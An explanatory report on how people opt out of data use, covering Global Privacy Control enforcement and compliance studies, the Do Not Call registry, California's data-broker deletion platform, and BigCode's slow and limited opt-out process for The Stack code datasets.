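State laws also address the dispute Microsoft caused by turning on Do Not Track for its users. According to the memorandum, most of these laws require the user to have made an affirmative choice, which rules out a signal sent by default. DuckDuckGo turns GPC on by default in its apps, though one could argue that people make that choice by installing a privacy browser. In July 2026 Chrome still had a Do Not Track setting, but its users needed an extension to send GPC. California will require browser makers to offer an opt-out signal from January 1, 2027.

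### The fines so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the first CCPA settlement in August 2022. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million, and the case established that a business must treat GPC as a valid opt-out. The next settlement over the signal came almost three years later. On September 9, 2025, CalPrivacy and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint sweep of businesses that appeared to ignore GPC. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Joint State Action Raises Stakes for Global Privacy Control Compliance* told the law firm's clients to expect violation letters soon afterwards.

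Cases have become more frequent since then. The table combines CalPrivacy's list with the amounts PPC Land reports and a later settlement described in *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026).

| Company | Date | Payment | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Ignored GPC |
| Healthline Media | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Kept sending data to advertisers after users opted out |
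| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Did not honor GPC |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Opt-outs failed across Disney+ and Hulu |
| PlayOn Sports | March 2026 | $1.1 million | Did not honor GPC |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 | Ignored browser signals, and a "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracker |

The Polaris investigation also led to Minnesota's first action under its own privacy law. In other cases, California penalized companies for offering no proper way to opt out. Lyft paid $1.8 million in October 2026 because its app had no opt-out, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). The following month, FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million for sharing visitors' data with advertisers without giving the visitors a choice, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*.

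The six payments in the table total less than $9 million over more than four years, a small sum for companies of this size. The CCPA allows $2,500 for each violation and $7,500 for each intentional one, so regulators could in principle demand much more from a company with millions of visitors. Settlements also require companies to change their practices, which may cost more than the fine.

### How many sites comply?

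#### Passing the refusal on

Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, tested whether sites pass a visitor's opt-out to the ad companies on their pages. Sites usually do this with a privacy string, a short code that the ad companies' software can read. The simplest kind has four characters, and the third is Y if the visitor has opted out. A site that acts on GPC might change the string from 1YNN to 1YYN.

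The researchers sent a crawler to 11,708 sites through a Los Angeles internet address. On each site the crawler worked through four steps:

1. It checked whether the page loaded any advertising or tracking company on a published list, which the researchers took as evidence that the site sold or shared data. They had read the privacy policies of 97 such companies, and 95% disclosed that the company bought or collected personal information.
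2. It recorded the site's privacy strings.
3. It sent the GPC signal and reloaded the page.
4. It read the strings again.

The researchers separately checked whether each site had published a file declaring that it honored GPC, and counted this file as a fourth kind of privacy string.

In December 2023 the crawler found evidence of selling or sharing on 9,578 sites, of which 3,226 had at least one privacy string. Every string showed the visitor as opted out on 1,411 of those 3,226 sites (44%), none did on 46%, and the strings disagreed on the rest. The share of sites where every string showed an opt-out was 43% in February 2024 and 45% (1,620 of 3,566) in April.

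These rates leave out the two-thirds of sites without a privacy string, which may have honored the signal in some other way or not at all. Even if all of them ignored it, about 17% of the sites that appeared to sell or share data in April 2024 fully passed on the opt-out. According to DuckDuckGo, only a handful of sites ever complied with Do Not Track.

An earlier study found that 12% of sites respected GPC in August 2022, the month of the Sephora settlement. The two studies chose their sites differently, so the rise from 12% to 44% is only a rough guide. Sebastian Zimmeck, who co-founded GPC and had reason to hope it would succeed, worked on both studies, yet Hausladen and colleagues describe "widespread disregard" for Californians' right to opt out. Zimmeck also co-wrote *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026), which describes compliance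 with GPC as improving steadily but slowly.

#### Setting advertising cookies

In March 2026 the privacy company webXray visited 7,634 popular websites from a home internet address in California, using an ordinary copy of Chrome. It visited each site twice, once with GPC on and once with it off. With the signal on, 55% of the sites still set advertising cookies.

webXray calculated each ad company's failure rate by dividing the number of cookies the company set with GPC on by the number it set with GPC off. The rate was 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft. Google's servers received the signal and replied with an advertising cookie anyway, while Meta's standard tracking code didn't check for the signal. Cookie banners from all 11 vendors that webXray tested sometimes failed to stop advertising cookies after a user had opted out.

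The companies rejected the findings. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* quotes Google as saying the audit rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding of how our products work". Microsoft said it stops sharing data for personalized advertising when it receives a GPC signal, but needs some cookies to operate its services. Meta called the audit "a marketing ploy" and argued that GPC restricts only certain uses of data and that website operators can override it.

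Meta's complaint about motive has some merit. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that webXray markets its product to litigators looking for privacy violations. A high failure rate is therefore good for its business. But the test is simple enough for a rival or a regulator to repeat, and no company denies, in the replies quoted, that the cookies were there. Microsoft's argument is stronger. California bans selling and sharing data, and a company could set a cookie without doing either. Outsiders can see the cookie but not what the company does with it on its own servers.

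#### Why the two figures don't match up

The 45% from April 2024 is Hausladen and colleagues' success rate among sites with a privacy string, while the 55% from March 2026 is WebXray's failure rate among all the sites it scanned. The two figures add up to 100 only by coincidence.

If a news site changes its privacy string to show that a visitor has opted out, but Google's server sets an advertising cookie anyway, the first study would count the site as a success and webXray would count it as a failure. If the site had no privacy string, it would not appear in the first study's 45%, but webXray would still count the cookie. Neither test shows whether an ad company used the visitor's data after she opted out.

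Researchers can get closer to answering that question by putting a product in a shopping cart with GPC turned on, then visiting other sites to see whether ads for it appear. Consumer Reports and Wesleyan University jointly studied 40 online retailers, and Consumer Reports' *Many Companies May Be Ignoring Opt-Out Requests Under State Privacy Laws* concludes that many of them appeared to ignore opt-outs.

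### Why sites fail under a legal duty

Some of the failures are bugs. Hausladen and colleagues told Raptive, an advertising company responsible for 192 of the sites they visited, that its sites did not opt users out on the first page they loaded. Raptive had put the GPC check in the wrong file, where it ran too late, and the company corrected the error. If the fix had been in place for the April 2024 crawl, 36% of sites would have opted visitors out of sales through the newest type of privacy string, instead of 15%. The researchers advise regulators to start with big publishers because one correction can fix hundreds of sites.

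Cookie banners have a similar problem with timing. A web page loads its parts one after another, so an ad company's code that loads before the banner software can begin tracking before anyone has checked for a refusal. Christo Wilson of Northeastern University explained this to CalPrivacy's board in slides published with those of Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues in *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026). The browser sends GPC with its first request, so a site can decide not to load the ad company's code at all. Wilson counted 223 outside companies whose code already reads the signal.

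Other sites deliberately ignore GPC when they think the law doesn't apply. The signal doesn't show where the user lives, so these sites guess the user's state from their internet address and honor the signal only in states that require it. Wyden argues that this deprives students, travelers and soldiers stationed elsewhere of rights they keep when they leave home. It also affects people who hide their internet address for privacy, and they are more likely than most to use GPC. Many sites show a notice only when they honor the signal. After Wyden's staff contacted them, several firms that supply consent software agreed to tell users when a site rejects their signal, or to let them correct the guessed state.

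The CCPA lets consumers sue over certain data breaches but leaves opt-out violations to the state. If a website does not honor a user's signal, the user can only complain to a regulator.

### The Do Not Call registry

GPC reaches a business automatically whenever the user visits its site. A registry works only if businesses check it, as US law requires telemarketers to do with the Do Not Call registry.

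The FTC opened the National Do Not Call Registry in 2003. Anyone can add a phone number for free, and it stays there until they remove it or give up the number. Before making sales calls, a company must get the registered numbers for the area codes it plans to call, and pay a fee if it needs more than five area codes. It must then check its calling lists against the registry at least every 31 days. This duty applies to both the telemarketer and the business whose products it sells, regardless of where they got the numbers, so purchased lists must be checked too.

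The registry has large exceptions. Political groups, charities and survey companies may still call, and so may any business the person has bought from in the past 18 months.

A company that calls a registered number can face a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per call. Someone who receives more than one such call from the same company within a year can also sue for up to $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the company broke the rules willfully. In 2020 the satellite television company Dish Network agreed to pay $210 million to settle a lawsuit by the federal government and four states over millions of unlawful calls.

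Legitimate companies mostly complied with the Do Not Call Registry, and people soon noticed. In a Harris poll in January 2004, 92% of those who had registered reported fewer telemarketing calls. By September 2024 the registry held 253 million numbers. Complaints to the FTC fell from about five million in the 2021 fiscal year to about two million in 2024, although phone companies had also begun to block more unwanted calls, and some people may have stopped complaining. Many of the remaining calls come from fraudsters, often abroad and using false caller IDs, who are already breaking more serious laws and have no reason to check the registry.

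Violations of Do Not Call are also unusually easy to notice, because the person who opted out gets the call. Someone who sends a GPC signal can't tell from the page whether the site has just sold her data.

### California's deletion platform

California has applied the registry idea to data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people who are not their customers. Before the state intervened, a person had to find and fill in each broker's opt-out form. Reporters found 35 brokers that had used code to keep their deletion pages out of Google's search results, according to *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026).

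On January 1, 2026, CalPrivacy opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, which a 2023 law known as the Delete Act had ordered it to build. A Californian files one request, and it goes to every registered broker, of which there are more than 600. Since August 1, 2026, each broker has had to do the following:

1. Visit the platform at least once every 45 days and collect the new requests.
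2. Compare them with its own records. CalPrivacy supplies identifiers such as email addresses in scrambled form, and the broker scrambles its own records the same way to look for matches, so the list doesn't reveal new addresses to the brokers who download it.
3. Delete the data of everyone it matches and tell its contractors to do the same.
4. Repeat the deletion every 45 days, in case it has acquired new data about the same person, and stop selling or sharing such data.

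The last duty deals with a weakness of one-time deletion, which does nothing about data that a broker buys the following month.

A broker that fails to delete owes $200 per request for each day it is late. More than 300,000 people signed up in the platform's first five months. A broker that held data on all of them and ignored every request would owe $60 million a day, compared with less than $9 million in total for the six GPC cases. From 2028, brokers must have an independent auditor check their compliance every three years.

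It is too early to judge the results. Brokers were processing requests by October, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), but the agency has warned that people may wait up to 90 days to see what a broker did with their requests. Those 300,000 people are less than 1% of Californians, so most residents' data remains for sale.

So far the agency's cases have been mostly about registration. In August 2026 it settled with an Iowa broker that had allegedly failed to register and demanded unnecessary information from people trying to opt out (Law360, *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*). In September a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late and to honor requests made through the platform (Law360, *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*). Registration is a sensible place to start, because the platform sends requests only to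 registered brokers.

Deletion covers only the broker and its contractors. If the broker sold a person's file to an insurer or a marketing firm before she signed up, the buyer can keep its copy unless it is also a registered broker.

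## How developers opt out of The Stack

BigCode set up its opt-out for The Stack voluntarily, whereas California needed a statute to make data brokers delete people's records. In the paper that introduced the dataset, BigCode argued that researchers should ask whether training on public code is ethical even if it is legal, and that developers might reasonably claim a say in whether their code enters a training set.

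The opt-out process is quick for developers who find it. Fewer than a hundred users and organizations had completed it by the time BigCode trained its second generation of models. Developers cannot use it to opt out their contributions to repositories they don't own.

### The licence first, then the opt-out

According to Hughes and colleagues, BigCode selected permissively licensed code because the licences suggested that developers welcomed reuse. It then added the opt-out because many of these developers had chosen their licences before anyone trained models on code.

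The dataset doesn't match Hughes and colleagues' statement that BigCode kept only licences without an attribution clause because it could not guarantee that a model would credit the code it had learned from. MIT, the licence BigCode detected most often, requires anyone who copies the code to keep the copyright notice. BigCode's inference from the licence is sound for authors who wanted reuse on any terms, but weaker for those who wanted credit.

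BigCode left code under the GPL and similar licences out of The Stack because copyleft advocates had already argued that models trained on their code, and the output of those models, would break the licence terms. Authors of that code did not have to submit opt-out requests.

The first version of The Stack also left out code without a licence, accepting only files found in a permissively licensed repository. BigCode's software had found no licence in 82% of the 137 million repositories it downloaded. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the second version accepted unlicensed files as well, and the third version kept that rule. An author who had never thought about licences was therefore excluded from the first version by default but included in the later ones. BigCode's reasoning does not cover her, since she never chose a licence that welcomed reuse.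 Only the opt-out takes her wishes into account, and she can use it only if she knows about it.

### From a form to a two-click request

The first procedure, in 2022, was slow and all-or-nothing:

1. The developer filled in a form with her GitHub username and the email address she used for her code.
2. BigCode invited her to a private repository.
3. She opened an issue there with the topic "remove my Github repositories from The Stack", which showed that she controlled the username.
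4. Someone at BigCode checked the request by hand and marked every public repository under that username for removal from the next release.

BigCode planned to eventually let people opt out individual repositories or files. It also considered extending opt-outs to work in other people's repositories by looking up which users had contributed to them.

On November 15, 2022 the project launched Am I in The Stack?, a web tool for looking up a username, and in March 2023 it announced a simpler procedure, according to BigCode's *Milestones*. The steps are now as follows:

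1. The developer types her GitHub username into the tool. The tool looks it up in a list of usernames and repositories that BigCode publishes for each version of the dataset, and displays the matches. For the second version, each match links to the copy held by Software Heritage, the nonprofit archive that supplied the code.
2. The tool creates a link to a new GitHub issue with the request already written. If she is logged in to GitHub, sending it takes two clicks.
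3. The issue lists the repositories the tool found, along with her commits (recorded changes to code) and her GitHub issues. She deletes from the list anything she is happy to leave in the dataset, or writes "all" to exclude everything.
4. BigCode checks that the username on the issue matches the owner of the repositories. Because the owner's name is part of a repository's address, software can do this.
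5. BigCode stores the approved request so that the code stays out of later versions too.

The Turing Way, an online handbook for researchers, describes the last step of opting out as joining a queue. The request has no effect until BigCode or Hugging Face releases another version, which may take a long time. Hugging Face sends people to the same tool and instructions for opting out of The Stack v3.

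The old private repository hid requests, but anyone can read the new issues. Outsiders can now count the requests and see whether they succeed, which was impossible with Do Not Track. But a developer has to object under her GitHub name, so employers and collaborators may see the objection, and researchers can find her. Xu and colleagues emailed 50 people who had opted out, and six (12%) answered their survey, compared with 3.3% for their earlier invitations. People who had opted out therefore seem to have been unusually willing to talk about it.

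#### What the tool misses

BigCode's *Am I in The Stack?* tool searches for the names of account owners, not code. According to its source code, it displays "No, your code is not in The Stack" to a developer who has no repositories of her own in the dataset, even if the dataset includes thousands of lines she wrote for someone else's project. This false answer may well lead her to stop looking. A developer whose code is in the dataset only because other people copied it gets the same answer.

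BigCode has also released tools that search the training data for matching text, so that people using its models can check whether generated code came from that data and credit the source. A developer could use them to find copies of her own code by searching for a distinctive line, but the opt-out process does not include this step.

Deleting a repository from GitHub is not enough to keep it out of The Stack. The second version may contain repositories that had already disappeared from GitHub, because Software Heritage had archived them. A developer who has also closed her GitHub account can no longer open an issue under the old name. She could write to the email address BigCode gives for people who have difficulty with the process, but she would have to persuade someone there that the account was hers.

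#### What a request covers

Developers can opt out repositories, commits or issues because BigCode collected all three for its first models. In March 2023 it released a 54-gigabyte collection of GitHub issues and applied the opt-outs to that too. The Stack v3 contains only a snapshot of each repository's files, so opting out commits or issues doesn't affect it.

BigCode trained its second generation of models, StarCoder2, on other material as well as code. Lozhkov and colleagues report that they removed opted-out material from source code, pull requests (proposed changes to a repository), issues and some notebooks, but not from documentation collected from websites or posts from Stack Overflow. A developer could therefore have had her code removed while her manual, hosted on a separate documentation site, stayed in the training data. The pre-filled request now also mentions Stack Overflow,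 although BigCode did not remove opted-out posts from that source for the StarCoder2 training run.

A developer who lists particular repositories in an opt-out request cannot include ones she has not yet created. Writing "all" seems safer for someone who objects to training in general, though it is unclear from the instructions whether it covers future projects.

### How many people have refused

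BigCode published a count for each of the first three releases that excluded opted-out code.

| Version | Cut-off date for requests | Who had opted out | What BigCode removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.1 | October 31 or November 15, 2022 | 9 people | 138 repositories |
| v1.2 | February 9, 2023 | 44 people | Their repositories |
| v2 | November 20, 2023 | 91 users and organizations | 1,561 repositories, with 22,066 files |

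The nine people in the first row owned 299 repositories between them. BigCode had already left out 161 of these, more than half, because they lacked a permissive licence, and it removed the other 138 (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023, *SantaCoder*). The second version of the dataset admitted unlicensed files, so some repositories like those 161 would have needed an opt-out to stay out.

Ben Allal and colleagues date v1.1 to October 31, four days after BigCode released the dataset, while BigCode's *Datasets* dates it to November 15, the day the lookup tool appeared. On either date, developers had had almost no chance to use the tool, so a count of nine is very weak evidence of what they wanted.

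The 44 people in the second row had opted out by the time BigCode prepared the data for StarCoder, its first large model. By May 3, 2023, people had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times, more than a thousand times for each of those 44, although one user can download a dataset many times.

The figures for the second version are the most detailed. Lozhkov and colleagues scanned 654 million files for malware, and the 22,066 files removed through opt-outs equal about 0.003% of that total, or one file in 30,000. This share is rough because the scan also covered pull requests, notebooks and issues, which the 22,066 leaves out. As a share of the source files they count for 32 popular languages, the opt-outs are between 0.003% and 0.004%, depending on whether one counts before or after the last rounds of filtering. The malware scan removed 59,442 files, more than two and a half times as many as the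 opt-outs.

#### What low uptake can show

These counts show that some developers object strongly enough to act, but removing their code had almost no effect on BigCode's work, since a model trained without one file in 30,000 will be practically the same. BigCode has never faced the prospect of widespread opt-outs, as advertisers did when a browser default threatened to make Do Not Track common. Its deletion of 22,066 files is good evidence that it keeps its word when the removals barely change the dataset.

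The opt-out counts don't show that everyone else agreed, because developers who have never heard of The Stack don't opt out either. BigCode publicized the tool mainly where people interested in AI would see it. Its milestones for 2022 and 2023 include one message, on December 12, 2022, meant specifically to raise awareness of the tool and the opt-out, and meetups at two AI research conferences. For the second version, it announced the coming training run on X and updated the tool. Neither would have reached a developer who maintains a small library and doesn't follow AI research.

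The opt-out request takes two clicks, so effort is unlikely to explain the 0.003% rate. Most of the developers concerned had probably never come across the process. Most of the artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed had never heard of robots.txt either, and many expected to use it once they had. Do Not Track was a setting inside a program people already used, and about 17% of American Firefox users turned it on. Nobody knows what the rate for The Stack would be if GitHub put a similar setting on every developer's account page. It might still be low, because choosing a permissive licence is already a sign of generosity.

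A better measure would be the share of people who opt out after looking themselves up. BigCode could in principle compare the number of requests with the number of visits to the tool that found a repository, but the published figures include only the requests.

### What BigCode heard from developers

Between January and March 2023, members of BigCode interviewed people at The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, and in the Turing Way community, both of which had code in the dataset. They also ran two international workshops, one for Open Data Day and one at the Mozilla Festival, where participants worked on designs for people's rights over training data. About 50 people took part in all, mainly from Europe and North America, including research scientists, community managers and software engineers.

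Everyone Hughes and colleagues interviewed had a good impression of the lookup tool, and none of them wanted to opt out. Participants valued the tool mainly because it informed people about how others use their data and let them act if they wished.

This is useful evidence that developers can want the right to refuse without wanting to use it, but weak evidence about how many would refuse. People who work on open research and attend workshops about data rights are likely to be more comfortable with sharing than most, and one of the card's authors worked at The Alan Turing Institute. Participants were also talking to members of the project they were judging. Even a random sample of this size would leave considerable doubt. If 6% of all owners wanted to opt out, a random group of 50 would still include none of them about one time in twenty, and 6% of the people whose code is in The Stack would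 be far more than 91.

People who opted out through the first version of the process gave quite different reasons when asked. Besides the complaints about consent, pay and liability, some did not want personal information in their code exposed. Li (2023) included this reason when presenting BigCode's work that August.

An opt-out addresses some of these complaints much better than others. It works fairly well for a developer whose files contain personal information, and BigCode also tries to remove names, passwords and email addresses from everyone's code before training. A developer who wants payment can use it to avoid working for free, but she still won't be paid. A developer who believes that a project should ask first has to accept a procedure she considers wrong in order to opt out.

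Xu and colleagues note that other fields that collect material from people, such as stem cell research and voice recording, normally ask first. The answers to their survey also depended on who was asked. Of all 32 respondents, most of them researchers, 19% mentioned consent when defining ethically sourced code generation in their own words, while half of the six who had opted out called for opt-in. The two groups overlap, and both are small.

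### Only the owner can refuse

Hughes and colleagues followed GitHub's own rules and let a repository's owner decide whether to opt out. Owners can already hide or delete their repositories on GitHub, so this gives nobody a new kind of power. It also makes requests hard to forge. If anyone could request the removal of any repository, someone could have a rival's project removed, and BigCode would have to investigate every claim.

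When one person wrote a project alone, that person is usually also its owner, but many important projects have one owner and hundreds of authors. Contributors often keep the copyright in the lines they wrote, but BigCode's procedure does not let them have those lines removed. The owner can remove everyone's work without consulting them, and may even have copied the code from elsewhere and written none of it.

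The username check is harder to apply to organizations. An organization's GitHub account cannot open an issue, so a person has to do it, and that person's username will not match the owner's. The 91 removals for the second version include organizations, so BigCode must have another way to accept their requests. Each organization still has to decide which of its members may make the request.

Letting individual contributors opt out would also be difficult, because files in shared projects tend to contain lines by several people. Deleting only one person's lines would leave code that doesn't run, and deleting every file that person had touched could remove most of a project. BigCode's early idea of tracing contributions through GitHub's public activity records would have identified who had sent changes to a repository, but someone would still have had to decide how much code to remove when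 one contributor objected.

#### The NixOS discussion

In July 2026, the contributor who started the NixOS thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"* could not file the request because of the owner-only rule. The contributor appealed to someone in the organization with high enough privileges.

Most of the replies were about the licence. Nixpkgs, the project's package collection, uses the MIT licence. The member who defended training on such code cited a principle from the free software movement that authors should imagine their worst enemy using the software in the way they would like least, and publish it only if the benefit to everyone else outweighs that.

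When the contributor complained about the missing copyright notices, the other member asked whether the licence was broken when Hugging Face copied the repository into the dataset or when a company trained a model on the dataset. The contributor thought it was both, because the dataset stores bare files, so its users have to work out which notice belongs to which file.

The member replied that Hugging Face does run licence detection on the files. Another participant noted that the notice must accompany only complete copies or a "substantial portion" of the software, and doubted that a model would often reproduce that much.

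The contributor seems to have the stronger case about the dataset, at least about the version meant for training. Licence detection labels each file with a licence, such as "MIT", and the name of its repository, but the notice with the author's name is normally in a separate licence file. MIT licence files are almost identical apart from the year and the name, and the training version keeps only one file from each group of near-identical ones, so most of the notices are probably missing. A user could still find them by following the repository's name back to GitHub. The case about training is more open, because it depends on whether a model contains a copy of the code in the legal sense, as a Munich court held for song lyrics that a model had memorized.

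The contributor could not have opted out even by proving that Hugging Face had broken the MIT licence, because BigCode checks only who owns the repository. The pre-filled request has no field for a reason. The NixOS organization, which owns the repository, could withdraw its code even if the licence allowed every use of it.

The participants disagreed about the benefits of withdrawing their code. One thought it pointless, since companies had surely trained on the code already. The contributor replied that a request had no downside and might keep the code out of future models. Another member wanted their own contributions used so that models would get better at Nix, the language the packages are written in. A fourth agreed that better tools would help people adopt NixOS, even though the project has rules about contributions written by language models.

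The member who wanted their code used thought the decision probably belonged to the project's Steering Committee and offered to put it on the next week's agenda. The thread doesn't record a decision. Opting out would have withdrawn the work of members who wanted models to learn from it, while doing nothing would have left the objector's work in the dataset. The contributor holds both the licence and the right to opt out only in personal projects, where, according to the same thread, the contributor now avoids permissive licences.

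## What happened to The Stack's opt-out requests

A developer who opts out of The Stack must wait for a release that excludes her code. BigCode prepared one before each of its own training runs, and so honored the requests it had received by then. At other times the wait could be long. For the first version of the dataset, it lasted almost three and a half years, and Hugging Face kept distributing the old files in the meantime.

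### The three-month plan

When BigCode introduced The Stack in 2022, it planned to remove opted-out code every three months, though it warned that the volume of requests might change the schedule. If it could no longer maintain the dataset, it planned to stop distributing it in its current form and tighten the terms of use, including for training new language models.

At first the project kept roughly to this schedule, releasing v1.1 five weeks after the original dataset and v1.2 about three and a half months after that.

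| Release | Published | Requests it applied | BigCode model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.1 | December 2022 | Up to November 15, 2022 | SantaCoder |
| v1.2 | March 2023 | Up to February 9, 2023 | StarCoder |
| v2 | 2024 | Up to November 20, 2023 | StarCoder2 |
| v1.3 | 2026 | Before July 29, 2026 | None reported |

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* lists v1.3 directly after v1.2. Their cut-off dates for opt-out requests are more than 41 months apart, long enough for 13 quarterly updates. A developer who sent her request on February 10, 2023, one day late for v1.2, had to wait until the summer of 2026 for a v1 release without her code.

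BigCode did not follow its plan for the end of the project either, because v1.2 stayed available throughout. The near-deduplicated copy, which BigCode recommends for training, has a separate page on Hugging Face. On July 25, 2026, the *Dataset Card for The Stack* on that page still listed v1.2 as the latest release and showed 20,100 downloads in the previous month. BigCode still had the three-month plan on its website the next day.

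Neither the changelog nor BigCode's documentation explains the gap, but the last column of the table suggests a reason. Each of the first three releases supplied data for a model that BigCode was about to train. After BigCode finished StarCoder, it had little use for v1, and another update would mainly have served the people who had opted out. One exception to this pattern is v2.1, which BigCode released with further removals after it had trained StarCoder2.

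When v1.3 finally came, it went beyond the opt-out requests and removed the repositories of users and organizations that no longer exist on GitHub. This helps people who had closed their accounts and so could not open an issue to opt out.

### The backlog

The GitHub repository where developers file opt-out requests had 1,664 issues by February 27, 2026, according to *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats*, a page from Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. BigCode had applied the requests of only 91 users and organizations when it prepared the dataset's second version in November 2023. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one person can open several issues and some requests may be invalid, but the great majority of requests must have arrived after that version was prepared.

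Issues across all of BigCode's repositories took an average of about two months to close, according to Ecosyste.ms, and opt-out requests make up 88% of the issues in those repositories. That average covers only closed issues, and Ecosyste.ms does not separate open from closed issues for the opt-out repository, so its data don't show how many requests are still open. Issues also average half a comment each, which means that hundreds of the opt-out requests must have received no written reply.

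The status of an opt-out issue doesn't reliably show whether the code has been removed, because BigCode can approve a request long before a release applies it. Someone could close an issue once the username matched, while the code remained in every downloadable version, or leave it open after a release had removed the code. To find out whether BigCode has acted, a developer has to look for her repositories in the latest version.

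At least one person seems to have made that check. A commenter in *Opt-out form* counted more than 1,700 requests and wrote that the earliest appeared not to "have even been serviced", because the code was still in the dataset. The commenter didn't specify which version. If it was v1.2, this is expected, since that version hadn't changed since early 2023.

Honoring the requests would remove very little code. The 91 users and organizations in 2023 accounted for 1,561 repositories, or about 17 each. If each of the 1,664 issues covered as many, they would cover about 28,500 repositories, roughly one in 8,000 of those that Hugging Face crawled for the third version, so the value of the code can't explain the delay. Preparing and publishing a new version of a multi-terabyte dataset takes staff time, and BigCode faced no penalty for putting it off.

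### The rule that downloaders must update

A new release changes only the copy on Hugging Face's servers. To get downloaded copies updated as well, BigCode requires people to accept terms before they download the first version, in which they agree to replace their copy with "the most recent usable version specified by the maintainers". Anyone who shares the dataset must include the same terms and make the next user accept them. *Terms of Use for The Stack*, a copy of the terms published by the software company Wind River in July 2023, has the same wording as Hugging Face's page three years later.

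The rule works in four steps:

1. The downloader gives Hugging Face an email address and username and accepts the terms.
2. The maintainers name the latest usable version in a pinned thread on the dataset's page.
3. They email the people who have downloaded the dataset to announce the change.
4. Each downloader replaces the old copy.

Only the maintainers can start this process. While v1.2 was the latest usable version, a company that trained on it was following the rule, even if hundreds of developers had asked BigCode to remove their code from it.

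The fourth step depends on the downloader's goodwill. The terms set no deadline or penalty and don't require anyone to report that an old copy is gone. Hugging Face could presumably cut off a user who broke them, or sue for breach of contract, but it would first have to learn what that user kept on a private server. The developer is in an even weaker position because the agreement is between the downloader and the dataset's maintainers. California's data brokers, by contrast, face daily penalties for failing to carry out deletion requests.

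Leandro von Werra (lvwerra), who led BigCode with Harm de Vries, explained in the pinned thread *Latest version of The Stack* that it exists to tell people which version is current. A later post advertises an "enriched" dataset of about 1.4 terabytes, which another user built from a reduced copy of The Stack. BigCode's next release will not change that dataset unless its maker rebuilds it.

The terms also don't cover models trained on the dataset. In the thread *Queries for the latest usable version*, kiyono asked whether a model trained on an old version would still be usable after an update or would have to be retrained. Nobody in the thread answered. Read literally, the rule covers only "your own version of The Stack", so a company could delete its old copy of the dataset and keep the model it had trained on that copy.

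### The complaint from arborelia

A developer with the username arborelia found the gap between versions by using BigCode's own lookup tool. The tool reported that arborelia's code was in v2.0.1 but no longer in v2.1. In *Legal issue(s)*, a report on the page of The Stack's second version, arborelia made three complaints:

- Hugging Face was still distributing v2.0.1.
- BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on v2.0.1, despite the rule about updating.
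- Both versions contained code without a licence, as well as code whose attribution clauses they did not follow correctly.

The first complaint is the strongest because people could still download the code after BigCode had processed the request and published a version without it. BigCode asks everyone else to move to the newest version, so its partner has little excuse for offering the old one.

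The second complaint is weaker because v2.1 came out too late for BigCode to train StarCoder2 on it. The complaint still shows how little an opt-out request could achieve after the November 2023 cut-off. According to arborelia, most opt-out requests were made in the year before the complaint, too late to affect v2.0.1.

BigCode's paper confirms the part of the third complaint about unlicensed code. Lozhkov and colleagues say they left out code under commercial licences because its authors did not intend it for commercial use, and code under copyleft licences because they were unsure how the copyleft community felt about training. They give no comparable reason for including files with no licence. The dataset therefore excludes GPL code, which the public may reuse on certain conditions, but includes code whose authors gave the public no permission to reuse it.

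The thread contains no reply from BigCode, whose members' posts carry a label with the project's name. The only reply is from a user without that label, who guessed that the repository would soon disappear from the dataset because it was small. This user was training models on the dataset and promised to leave arborelia's repository out. The promise was voluntary and depended on the user happening to read the thread.

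In a second *Legal issue(s)* report, on the original StarCoder model's page, arborelia repeated the complaint and again got no reply. That report was about the wrong model, since BigCode trained the original StarCoder on v1.2 of The Stack, which has no unlicensed repositories.

The closest thing to an official defense is in the *Opt-out form* thread, where a participant named clem answered criticism of Hugging Face. He called The Stack a "practical middle ground", saying that other companies secretly train on GitHub code and offer no opt-out. His critic called this a false choice, since Hugging Face could have asked developers for permission. Neither discussed how long opt-out requests took.

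### The Stack v3

Hugging Face released the third version in July 2026. The company's code research team, not BigCode, made it, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But von Werra is among the dataset's authors, and Hugging Face kept BigCode's lookup tool and opt-out procedure.

Hugging Face published both the 15.9-terabyte training set and the full corpus, which contains 113.7 terabytes of code in 770 programming languages. Hugging Face puts the training set at about 4.9 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), roughly nine times as many as in the second version.

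A change in the dataset's format also matters for people who opt out. The second version listed file identifiers, and users fetched the contents from Software Heritage's archive. The third includes the contents, so everyone who downloads it has the code itself.

Hugging Face applied opt-out requests before the release and promises to remove further repositories before each patch release. It has not published a patch schedule or the number of repositories it removed. At launch, the changelog had one entry, for v3.0.

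The v3 documentation omits the update rule. Neither the card for the training set nor Hugging Face's card for the full corpus includes a request that downloaders move to a newer version. The collection's Open Data Commons Attribution License allows commercial and noncommercial use with credit to the source, and the individual files keep their original licences. A company that downloaded v3.0 could therefore keep training on it after a patch release without breaking any condition on either card. The old rule was nearly impossible to enforce, but it gave a careful company's lawyers a reason to ask which version their engineers were using.

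Another account on Hugging Face has already reposted rows from the training set with the original dataset card, and the repost's page showed 40 downloads in a month. A patch to Hugging Face's own dataset will not change the reposted rows.

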